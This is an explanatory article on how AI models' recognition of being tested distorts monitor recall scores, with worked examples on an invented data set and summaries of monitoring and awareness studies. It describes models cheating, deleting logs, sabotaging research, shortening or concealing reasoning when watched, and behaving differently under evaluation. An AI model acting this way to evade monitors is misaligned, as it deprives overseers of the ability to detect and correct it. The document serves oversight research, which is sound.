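# Estimating how evaluation awareness biases monitorability scores

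## Monitorability scores and evaluation awareness

Developers increasingly run AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They often add a monitor, a second model or program that reads the agent's transcript and raises an alert if the agent appears to have misbehaved. The transcript is the record of one run, including the prompt, the model's reasoning, its actions and its answer, or whatever part of these the monitor receives. Agents differ in their monitorability. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines this as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

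Monitorability scores come from tests, because developers can reliably know what an agent did only in a test. But models often recognise tests, and a model that thinks it is being tested may reason, act or write differently from how it would when working for a customer. The score can then overestimate or underestimate how well the monitor will work in real use, so anyone who relies on it needs some estimate of that error.

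Developers already rely on monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, describes misalignment monitoring on every tool-using run in Astra's external deployment. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) drew on the AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models and reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

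### What the monitor reads

According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. A monitor may see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or all three. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced a suite of tests that other researchers have since adopted, compared these arrangements. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

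A monitorability score can be low either because the reasoning omits the relevant information or because the monitor cannot make sense of information that is there. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a later post that released part of the suite. They add that some omissions are harmless. For example, a monitor that knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow a long multiplication in which the agent skips that step. The score therefore depends on the agent, the monitor and which parts of the transcript the monitor sees. A stronger monitor may raise the score even if the agent has not changed.

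### Recall, specificity and g-mean²

To score a monitor, a tester needs a way to identify misbehaviour that is independent of the monitor. If a company learns of misbehaviour only by following up its monitor's alerts, it will know only about the cases the monitor caught, and the monitor will appear to miss nothing. With an independent label, such as a check of whether the agent altered a file it had no permission to touch, the tester can also count the missed cases in transcripts nobody opened.

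With labels in hand, the tester can work out two rates and their product:

- Recall = misbehaving transcripts with an alert ÷ all misbehaving transcripts
- Specificity = clean transcripts without an alert ÷ all clean transcripts
- g-mean² = recall × specificity

Recall is also called the true positive rate, sensitivity or catch rate, and specificity is also called the true negative rate. The score is called g-mean² because the product of the two rates is the square of their geometric mean. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracks the score during a model's training, also defines it as sensitivity multiplied by specificity. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that decides by coin toss classifies half the misbehaving transcripts and half the clean ones correctly, so it scores 0.25. One that flags every transcript has perfect recall but zero specificity, so it scores 0.

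OpenAI's suite uses g-mean² instead of the more familiar F1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and precision depends on how common misbehaviour is. If a monitor with 80% recall and 95% specificity is run on 1,000 transcripts from a model that misbehaves in 500 of them, it catches 400, misses 100 and raises 25 false alerts, for an F1 of 0.86. If a second model misbehaves in only 20 of 1,000 transcripts, the same monitor catches 16, misses 4 and raises 49 false alerts, and F1 drops to 0.38. The monitor is equally good at telling good conduct from bad in both cases, and g-mean² is 0.76 both times. G-mean² is therefore the better choice for comparing models that misbehave at different rates, as developers do when they compare a new model with an old one.

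g-mean² doesn't change with the *number* of misbehaving transcripts as long as they remain equally easy to catch. But if the *kind* of misbehaviour changes so that a larger share is hard to spot, recall falls, and g-mean² falls with it. The score also doesn't show which of the two rates is low. A monitor with 70% recall and 95% specificity gets the same score as one with 95% recall and 70% specificity, but the first misses three in ten misbehaving transcripts, while the second misses one in twenty and wrongly flags three in ten harmless ones. For someone worried about undetected misbehaviour, recall is the rate that matters.

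### Three kinds of test

OpenAI built the suite from 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The evaluations fall into three kinds, which differ mainly in how the tester gets an independent label.

In an intervention test, the tester changes one thing in the agent's input and checks whether the monitor can find the effect in the agent's reasoning. For example, the tester might add a hint to a multiple-choice question and run the question many times with and without it. Suppose the model picks the hinted answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% of runs with it. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60 of every 80 hinted answers, or three quarters. The tester can't tell which answers those are, because some of the runs would have ended on the same answer anyway. The suite therefore scores the monitor on the overall proportion rather than on each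 run. The method doesn't work when the hint has little or no effect, so Guan and colleagues filter out such cases before they compute the score.

Process tests use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. *GPQA Physics*, one of the sets in the suite, consists of physics questions for which the testers have listed the theorems a solution can rest on. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly took one of the listed routes, and the monitor has to find that route in the reasoning. The tests have no matching set of cases in which the model is known not to have taken a listed route, because a model that answers incorrectly may have used the right theorem and made an arithmetic mistake. Process tests therefore measure only recall (sensitivity), and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a study that reuses six of the suite's evaluations on 12 models, reports sensitivity alone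 for these tests.

In an outcome-property test, the tester sets a coding task with requirements that no honest solution can meet, so an agent that passes all the checks must have cheated. The monitor has to detect the cheating from the agent's reasoning or actions. The label is reliable only if the task has no honest solution. If the model finds a legitimate solution that the tester overlooked, the tester will label an honest transcript as misbehaving, and a monitor that correctly doesn't flag it will lose recall.

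Of the three, the outcome-property tests are closest to a monitor's job in deployment, because they measure whether it catches an agent doing something wrong. The other two measure whether a model's reasoning reveals an influence or a method, which may be innocent. They still work when a model rarely misbehaves, though OpenAI calls it an open question how well such neutral tests predict real failures. For the outcome tests, a shortage of misbehavior is a practical problem. Guan and colleagues withhold any result based on fewer than three positive cases. That threshold is low, because with three transcripts of misbehavior, recall can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

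Other developers have begun to report the same measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives g-mean² for the Beam model and for GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, using 30 responses for each version of a prompt. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a different type of measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model grade the reasoning behind correct answers to hard questions, with one mark from 0 to 4 for whether a human could follow the text and another for whether the text contained every step needed to reach the answer. All five models they tested averaged above 95% of the maximum on both. These marks are easy to obtain, and a sharp fall in them would be a useful warning. However, they cannot be turned into a catch rate because the test contains no misbehaviour to catch, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge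 that the method may overestimate how monitorable a model is in practice.

### What happens when the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is verbalised when the model states it in its reasoning or output. Many models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Berglund and colleagues in which frontier models did well above chance when asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use. In Astra, OpenAI tracks a broader category called verbalised metagaming, which covers any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI had already listed growing evaluation awareness and limited realism among the limitations of its suite, and warned that the results might not carry over to misbehaviour in real use.

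Evaluation awareness could raise or lower a monitor's measured recall. A model that thinks a scenario is a test may see no reason to be discreet. It might write that the company in the prompt looks made up, that the testers evidently want to see whether it will delete the logs, and that it will now delete them. A monitor would easily catch this. If the same model deleted logs during real work, it might write only a line or two of bland planning, in which case the test overstates what the monitor will catch.

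Some indirect evidence supports this direction. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, compared prompts that openly push a model towards hidden behaviour with prompts in which some detail of the task sways it without any instruction to hide. With the open push, a monitor detected 60 to 94% of the shifts in behaviour across seven models, and even models told to conceal the instruction revealed it in their reasoning. They conclude that scores from tests that use open prompts may be too high. They varied the prompt rather than the model's awareness. But a prompt that orders an agent to carry out a secret side task probably also looks like a test, so in an ordinary evaluation it is hard to separate the effect of the open instruction from that of evaluation awareness.

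Evaluation awareness could just as easily have the opposite effect. A model that suspects a grader is reading its reasoning may write less or leave out the incriminating part, and the test would then understate what the monitor catches when the model has no such suspicion. Recent models are better at altering their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra followed instructions to alter its own reasoning in 60.9% of cases for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the testers told Astra that its chain of thought was being observed, it sometimes produced far fewer reasoning tokens. Since longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, that alone could lower recall.

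Neither finding shows how a model behaves when it only suspects a test. Telling a model about a monitor differs from letting it infer that the scenario is artificial, and a model in deployment may also suspect a monitor. The ability to control reasoning also does not reliably predict a lower score. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship depended on the type of control and on the evaluation.

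Awareness may also affect whether the model misbehaves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports mixed evidence. Some experiments found that reasoning about being tested reduces covert actions, while others found little effect on the answers of open-weight models. Recall is calculated only from transcripts in which the model misbehaves, so if awareness makes a model behave better, few of those transcripts will be aware ones. The recall figure could then be misleading even if awareness had no effect on how openly the model writes, provided that misbehaviour in aware and unaware transcripts differs for some other reason in how easy it is to catch.

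### Deployment recall and an invented data set

Deployment recall is the monitor's recall on misbehaviour that occurs in real use. It is the quantity a developer would like to know and usually cannot measure directly, because real traffic arrives without labels. The bias of a test is the measured value minus the deployment value:

bias = measured recall − deployment recall

A positive bias means that the test makes the monitor look better than it is. Bias differs from sampling error, which is the random variation that comes from testing on a limited number of transcripts. Running more of the same tests reduces sampling error but not bias.

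The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the estimation. A developer runs one agent 2,000 times on outcome-property tests, with a single monitor that reads the whole transcript. The developer labels each run as misbehaving or clean from its outcome. A separate detector, which can make mistakes, then classifies each transcript as aware or unaware. "Labelled aware" refers to the detector's classification, which may differ from the model's true state.

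| Invented data set | Transcripts | Misbehaving | Caught by the monitor | Clean | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled aware | 1,200 | 120 | 108 | 1,080 | 54 |
| Labelled unaware | 800 | 200 | 120 | 600 | 12 |
| Pooled | 2,000 | 320 | 228 | 1,680 | 66 |

Pooled recall is 228 ÷ 320, or 71.3%. The monitor left 1,614 of the 1,680 clean transcripts unflagged, so specificity is 96.1% and g-mean² is 0.68. If the transcripts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for recall is roughly 66 to 76%.

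That interval describes how much recall might vary if the developer repeated the same tests on the same mixture of transcripts. It doesn't cover customers' traffic, where the model may suspect a test in far fewer than the 60% of transcripts labeled aware here. The invented test's 71.3% would be about 11 percentage points too high if deployment recall were 60%, and about 9 too low if it were 80%. The counts in the table are compatible with either, so they alone can't establish how far 71.3% is from deployment recall, or in which direction.

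<!-- Note for the editor: S7 and S17 (the paper "Monitoring Monitorability") are not used. The researcher's note says the tool marks that paper "not to be used" under any address and asks you to confirm its use; I found no confirmation. The case for g-mean² over F1 is therefore given as arithmetic, not as the paper's own stated reason. -->

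## Labelling which transcripts are aware

Any estimate of how much awareness distorts the 71.3% recall in the invented data set depends on which transcripts are labelled "aware". A developer cannot observe what a model believed during a run, and has to infer it from the reasoning the model wrote, its answers to questions afterwards, or its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text). These sources often give different results for the same model, and sometimes for the same transcript.

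### Reading the reasoning for stated suspicion

The usual method is to give each transcript to a judge, a second language model instructed to look for places where the first model says it suspects a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the awareness rates in developers' system cards typically come from such judges. The method is inexpensive and labels each transcript individually, provided the developer can read the model's reasoning.

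The judge detects only verbalised awareness, so a model that recognises a test without saying so gets the same label as one that never noticed. Awareness sometimes shapes the reasoning without being stated, as when a model that suspects a test decides to be especially careful and professional. If the judge rarely mislabels unaware transcripts, the share it labels aware is a lower bound on the true share.

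Judges can also err in the other direction, partly because "this is a test" has more than one meaning. *A Model Organism* distinguishes recognising a test question from recognising that someone is evaluating the model's conduct. In Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, the judge found the first kind of recognition in 34.5% of responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the second kind in none. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it found the first kind in 0.5% of responses and the second in 14%. The second kind matters more for a monitorability test, because a model that notices it is answering an exam question has no particular reason to conceal anything. A judge will mix the two kinds unless its instructions separate them.

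The rate of stated awareness can also change because a model's writing style changes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being evaluated than the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes this mainly to more frequent refusals and a new way of phrasing them. The model's reasoning about tests changed much less.

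### Asking the model afterwards

A developer can instead show the model a finished transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. This gives an answer for every transcript, doesn't depend on the model volunteering anything, and works on models whose activations the developer cannot read. However, the answer only shows whether the model can recognise the transcript as a test when asked about it and shown the whole record. The model may never have considered the possibility during the run.

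Asking during the run would be worse, because the question could change what the model does next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Claude Fable 5.2 in one environment built to tempt models into cheating. Adding a single line that said the environment was part of a benchmark lowered the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%.

The wording of the question affects the result even when the model is asked after the run. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and wrote or collected 20 questions to ask the model. Some ask outright whether the conversation is an evaluation, while others ask, for example, whether it seems to have arisen naturally. The score for a transcript is the share of the chosen questions to which the model gives the "evaluation" answer. Earlier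 work had picked five questions that suited one model and used them on every other model. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08 on the scale described below, so they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model.

The AUROC, also written AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test transcript than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Across 12 models, Li and colleagues measured values from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. These figures measure how well models tell tests from real use. They are not error rates for detecting awareness, because a model can fail to notice a test or mistake an ordinary customer for one.

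Li and colleagues also found that scores depend on which model wrote the transcript. They had six models judge real-use transcripts from all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and differences between the writing models explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. They should have explained none, because every transcript came from real use. The effect remained when the judging model rewrote up to the last nine messages. A developer who compares its own model's test transcripts with real conversations written by other models may therefore be measuring writing style as well as awareness. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same model family where they exist, and otherwise adjusting the scores statistically to move them part of the way towards that family's distribution.

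In some versions of the method, the model compares a test transcript with a real one and picks out the test. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a similar measure, the realism win rate, in which a judge compares each test transcript with many real ones. In one version, the real transcripts were 25 coding sessions by one of the researchers. Those sessions had lower stakes than the tests, so a judge could do well just by picking the more alarming transcript. Comparisons help identify which tests look artificial, but they don't show whether the model being tested noticed the test in a particular run.

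### Reading internal activations

Activations could in principle reveal awareness that a model neither states nor admits to. The simplest tool is a linear probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probes by giving each model 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction.

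Other tools translate activations into words. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more disposed to produce. According to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*, Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a staged blackmail scenario, and the results included "fake" and "fictional". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without mentioning it. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, but these can still be false, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked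 the cases with other methods.

A reading of this kind can miss awareness that the model encodes in some other way, and it can pick up the idea of a test when the model doesn't believe it is being tested. A long transcript also yields activations at thousands of positions and dozens of layers. To label the transcript, the developer has to choose which activations to read, how to combine them and where to put the cut-off.

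To choose well, the developer would need transcripts already known to be aware or unaware. *A Model Organism*, published in November 2026, describes an attempt to create some. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the sign in its answers but not mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign then labels awareness that the model does not put into words.

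The sign does seem to vary with the model's beliefs about whether it is being evaluated. On HarmBench, it appeared in 5% of responses by default and in 94% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. When the prompt stated that it was not, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of responses on every benchmark in that comparison. The researchers then tested whether activation-reading tools, built on the original model, could predict the sign before it appeared.

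Probes, Jacobian lens readouts and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) did not reliably identify aware transcripts. Across four benchmarks, the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66, the best Jacobian lens readout 0.72, and the best activation oracle readout 0.63. On one benchmark, none of the three did clearly better than chance. These figures are for the best of many variants, so a developer who had to choose a tool in advance could expect somewhat worse results.

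The share of aware transcripts a tool would find is a more useful number for someone labelling transcripts. If the scores of aware and unaware transcripts follow normal curves of equal width, a tool with an AUC of 0.66 that mislabels 10% of the unaware transcripts will find about 24% of the aware ones. A tool with an AUC of 0.72 will find about 32% at the same error rate.

A high score on a single benchmark can be misleading. One probe reached 0.93 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, but scored below 0.5 on the other three benchmarks. The BBH prompts began with one of two words, and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97, so the probe may have been detecting the question's format. The study also has little bearing so far on agents. The sign was rare (6.3% and 0.4%) on two sets of tool-using tasks, even when the prompt said it was an evaluation, so the researchers lack usable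 labels for the kind of transcript that monitors mostly read.

### Where the methods disagree

The clearest disagreement comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in the model's system card. The Institute spent three days checking whether an early version of the model would sabotage safety research in a simulated company, and compared it with two older models.

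| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the evaluation out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rate of unprompted mentions of evaluation fell by about four fifths, while the rate at which the models recognised an evaluation when asked about a single interaction more than tripled. If the two rates describe comparable interactions, a judge that relied on mentions could have found at most 88% of the interactions that Opus 4.5 recognised as evaluations when asked, and at most 5% of those that Opus 4.6 recognised.

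The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% probably exaggerates the change, though. Opus 4.5 seldom called a single interaction a test, but when shown two conversations side by side, it picked the right one 72% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Opus 4.6 did only eight points better. Part of the increase may therefore come from Opus 4.6 being more willing to answer "evaluation". The two measures also rank Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differently. Sonnet called slightly more single interactions tests, but was worse at telling a test from a real conversation when shown both.

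Stated awareness also varies from one test to another. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, worked with early versions of Opus 4.6 and saw so much verbalised awareness that it declined to give a formal assessment. The Institute's 2.3% describes how Opus 4.6 behaved in the Institute's scenarios, and a developer can't apply it, or any other published rate, to a different set of tests. Stated awareness can also be higher in newer models, as Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which verbalised awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

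Methods can disagree about individual transcripts as well as averages. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared a probe with a text judge on the same prompts, using six open-weight models. In each model, the probe could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But its scores had almost no relation to the judge's. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both methods put the prompts in the same order, stayed below 0.19 at every layer, about what a random direction in the activations would give. A strong correlation was perhaps unlikely anyway, because the judge found so little stated awareness in these models. Still, a developer who switched from one method to the other would have labelled a largely different set of transcripts as aware.

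### What 43% means for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now publishes an awareness figure based on activations. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

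Anthropic's measure looks for cases in which the model privately takes the scenario to be a test and this belief affects a choice that matters. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readouts show no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence, as well as awareness that is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or higher requires the readouts to link awareness to a particular choice or action.

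The 43% figure is the share of transcripts in which a judge concluded that awareness of being in a test had influenced what Mythos 5.2 did. The share with any awareness at all could be much larger, because a transcript in which the model recognised the test but did not act differently scores 5 or less. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave the true prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect of awareness on the model's behaviour.

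The second complaint matters more for estimating bias. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is weaker evidence than the result of an experiment that changes the awareness. The 43% figure also doesn't separate choices that made the model easier to monitor from those that made it harder, and it covers audit transcripts in general, whereas recall depends only on transcripts in which the model misbehaved. Anthropic treats its awareness measures as imperfect. In its 2026 Risk Report, the company accepts that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

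### Choices to fix before labelling

Several labelling choices can change the result, so a developer should make them before seeing how recall differs between the groups. Otherwise, the developer could easily keep adjusting the labels until the difference looks right.

The score threshold can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a judge scored 3,000 responses from each model from 0 to 3, where 1 meant weak or ambiguous signs of awareness and 2 meant an explicit statement. The judge had instructions to pick the lower score when in doubt. For Olmo3-32B, about 183 responses count as aware at a threshold of 1, but only about four at a threshold of 2. Anthropic's cut-off of 6 suits a study of awareness that affects choices, but anyone who reused it to separate aware from unaware transcripts would put every case of inconsequential awareness in the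 unaware group. The safest course is to name one main threshold in advance and also report results at a second.

A suspicion that arises after the misbehaviour can't have caused it. If an agent deletes some logs and remarks five steps later that the files look fake, the remark may help the monitor by drawing attention to the deletion, but it is weak evidence of the agent's state of mind when it acted. The judge should therefore record where the first sign of awareness appears, and the developer should decide whether later signs count. Suppose that 20 of the 120 misbehaving transcripts labelled aware in the invented data set contain only such late remarks, and that the monitor caught all 20. Relabelling these as unaware lowers recall from 90% to 88% among transcripts labelled aware and raises it from 60% to 64% among those labelled unaware, which shrinks the gap from 30 points to 24.

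Finally, the judge shouldn't be shown the monitor's verdict. If it's told that the monitor raised an alert, it may be more likely to label an ambiguous sentence as a sign of awareness. In the invented data, shifting ten of the caught transcripts from unaware to aware in this way would widen the gap to 33 points, even though the agent's behavior was the same. For the same reason, one model shouldn't give both verdicts in a single response.

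### What missed labels do to the estimate

Even a careful judge will miss some aware transcripts. Suppose the judge in the invented data set finds only 60% of the misbehaving transcripts in which the model was aware, and never labels an unaware one aware. It labelled 120 transcripts aware, so the model was aware in 120 / 0.6 = 200 misbehaving transcripts. The judge missed 80 of these, which are among the 200 it labelled unaware.

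The monitor caught 120 of those 200, which gives the 60% recall for the group. To find its recall on the truly unaware transcripts, the developer has to take out the 80 that don't belong:

recall on truly unaware = (caught, labelled unaware − caught, missed by the judge) ÷ (labelled unaware − missed by the judge)

If the monitor caught the 80 at the same 90% rate as the transcripts labelled aware, it caught 72 of them. The other 48 it caught were among the 120 truly unaware transcripts, so its recall on those is 40%.

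The 90% is an assumption that the data can't confirm. The monitor may have caught all 80, in which case it caught only 40 of the 120 truly unaware transcripts, a recall of 33%. Or it may have missed all 80, in which case it caught all 120, a recall of 100%. So even the direction of the gap is uncertain. Recall is 94% on truly aware transcripts and 33% on the rest in the first case, and 54% and 100% in the second. Pooled recall is 71.3% in both cases because it doesn't use the labels.

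The same calculation for other judges shows how quickly the range widens:

| Share of aware misbehaving transcripts the judge finds | Number it misses | Recall on truly unaware, if the monitor catches 90% of those missed | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 30 | 55% | 53% | 71% |
| 75% | 40 | 53% | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 80 | 40% | 33% | 100% |
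| 50% | 120 | 15% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% figure may be too high, because the judge and the monitor read the same text, and both have difficulty with a transcript in which the model wrote very little. If the monitor catches only 60% of the transcripts that the judge missed, no correction is needed, and recall on truly unaware transcripts is 60%. If it catches 40% of them, the true figure is 73%, and the uncorrected estimate was too low. But a model can also describe its misbehaviour plainly without mentioning a test, so the monitor's rate could stay near 90%. A developer who doesn't know which pattern is more common should report the whole range.

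Labelling unaware transcripts as aware affects the estimated recall on unaware transcripts less. Suppose the judge still finds 60% of the aware transcripts but also labels 5% of the unaware ones aware, and that neither kind of error depends on whether the monitor raised an alert. The counts then imply about 189 aware transcripts with 93% recall and 131 unaware ones with 40%. The 40% estimate is unchanged because the false labels remove the same share of caught and missed transcripts from the unaware group. This no longer holds if the judge's errors depend on the alert.

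All of this requires an estimate of the share of aware transcripts that the judge finds, which is hard to get. Hand-checking a sample shows how well the judge detects stated awareness, but not unstated awareness. Another option is to run the judge on tests whose prompts tell the model that it is being evaluated, but the model may then be more likely to mention the evaluation, which would make the estimate too high.

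The sample of known aware transcripts also has to be large. If the judge finds 30 out of 50, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 46% to 72%. If the monitor catches 90% of the aware transcripts the judge misses, a true rate of 72% implies that the monitor's recall on truly unaware transcripts is 51%. A true rate of 46% would mean that the judge missed about 141 aware transcripts and the monitor caught about 127 of them, which is impossible because the monitor caught only 120 transcripts in the whole group labelled unaware. So either the judge finds more than 46% of the aware transcripts or the monitor catches fewer than 90% of the ones the judge misses.

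<!-- Note for the editor: the activation-reading results "across 16 evaluations" are left out because none of the supplied pages carries the figures. -->

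## Comparing monitor recall in aware and unaware transcripts

A developer can score the monitor separately on aware and unaware transcripts once every transcript has a label. In the invented data set, the monitor caught 108 of the 120 misbehaving transcripts labelled aware and 120 of the 200 labelled unaware.

| Invented data set | Share misbehaving | Recall | Specificity | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
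| Labelled aware | 10% | 90% | 95% | 0.855 |
| Labelled unaware | 25% | 60% | 98% | 0.588 |
| Pooled | 16% | 71.3% | 96.1% | 0.68 |

The monitor's recall is 30 percentage points higher on transcripts labelled aware than on those labelled unaware. The monitor also raises more false alerts on the aware transcripts, flagging 5% of the clean ones compared with 2% in the unaware group. Some of the 30-point difference may therefore arise because the monitor alerts more readily when an agent talks about tests and graders, whether or not the agent has done anything wrong.

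If the monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score, the developer can check this by raising the alert threshold for the aware group until its false alert rate is also 2%. If the scores of clean and misbehaving transcripts follow normal curves of equal width, the higher threshold would lower recall on the aware group from 90% to about 81% and shrink the gap to 21 points.

### Why only misbehaving transcripts count

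Recall is the share of misbehaving transcripts that the monitor flags, so the comparison has to leave out the clean ones. Comparing alert rates across all transcripts would wrongly suggest that recall is higher in the unaware group. The monitor raised 162 alerts on the 1,200 transcripts labelled aware (13.5%) and 132 on the 800 labelled unaware (16.5%). The unaware group has the higher alert rate because it contains more misbehaviour, even though the monitor catches a smaller share of it.

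Real models may differ in the same way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that verbalised awareness is associated with safer behaviour across models.

The weights also have to come from the misbehaving transcripts. Pooled recall is an average of the two groups' recall, weighted by each group's share of the misbehaviour:

0.375 × 90% + 0.625 × 60% = 71.3%

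Transcripts labelled aware make up 60% of the data set but only 37.5% of the misbehaving transcripts. A developer who used 60% as the weight for aware transcripts would get a recall of 78%, which is wrong because recall is calculated only on misbehaving transcripts.

Recall is calculated only over misbehaving transcripts, so its sample size is the number of those transcripts. Anglin (2026) makes the same point about text classifiers in general in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, and calculates that it takes roughly 140 positive cases to estimate a recall of 90% to within 5 points either way at 95% confidence, and roughly 320 for a recall of 70%. The invented agent misbehaves in only a tenth of the transcripts labelled aware, so the developer would need about 1,400 of them to get 140 misbehaving ones.

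### Which tests allow the split

The split is simplest for outcome-property tests, where every transcript has its own label for misbehaviour. It also works for process tests, although these give only recall.

Intervention tests are harder to split by awareness. In these tests, a developer compares runs with and without a hint to work out how many answers the hint must have caused. To do this for aware transcripts alone, the developer would compare aware runs with the hint to aware runs without it. But an odd hint can itself trigger evaluation awareness, so the two sets may differ in more than the hint.

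There may also be too few aware runs for this comparison. Guan and colleagues run each version of a prompt 30 times, using 18 runs to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the other 12 to score the monitor. If the model is aware in a tenth of its runs, it will be aware in only about one of those 12.

### How precise the gap is

If the transcripts are independent, the standard error of the gap in the invented data is

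√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 120 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) = 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 21 to 39 points. On these assumptions, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

The same formula works badly for small groups with high recall. If the monitor had caught 9 out of 10 aware transcripts, the formula would give a recall interval of 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval, one of several alternatives Anglin found reliable, gives 60% to 98%. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 cases and high recall, the formula's interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less.

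Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Developers usually run each test scenario several times, and a monitor that catches the agent in one run of a scenario will probably catch it in the next. Ten runs of one scenario therefore give less information than one run each of ten scenarios. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as separate observations.

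The design effect is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. For clusters of equal size,

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

where B is the number of transcripts in each cluster and ρ is the intra-class correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. For recall, B counts only misbehaving transcripts.

Suppose the developer ran 200 scenarios ten times each, and the agent misbehaved in every run of 32 scenarios and in no run of the others. Of those 32, the detector labelled all runs of 12 scenarios aware and all runs of the other 20 unaware. With a within-scenario correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the interval becomes √3.7, or 1.92, times as wide and runs from about 13 to 47 points. The 120 misbehaving transcripts labelled aware carry as much information as about 32 independent ones.

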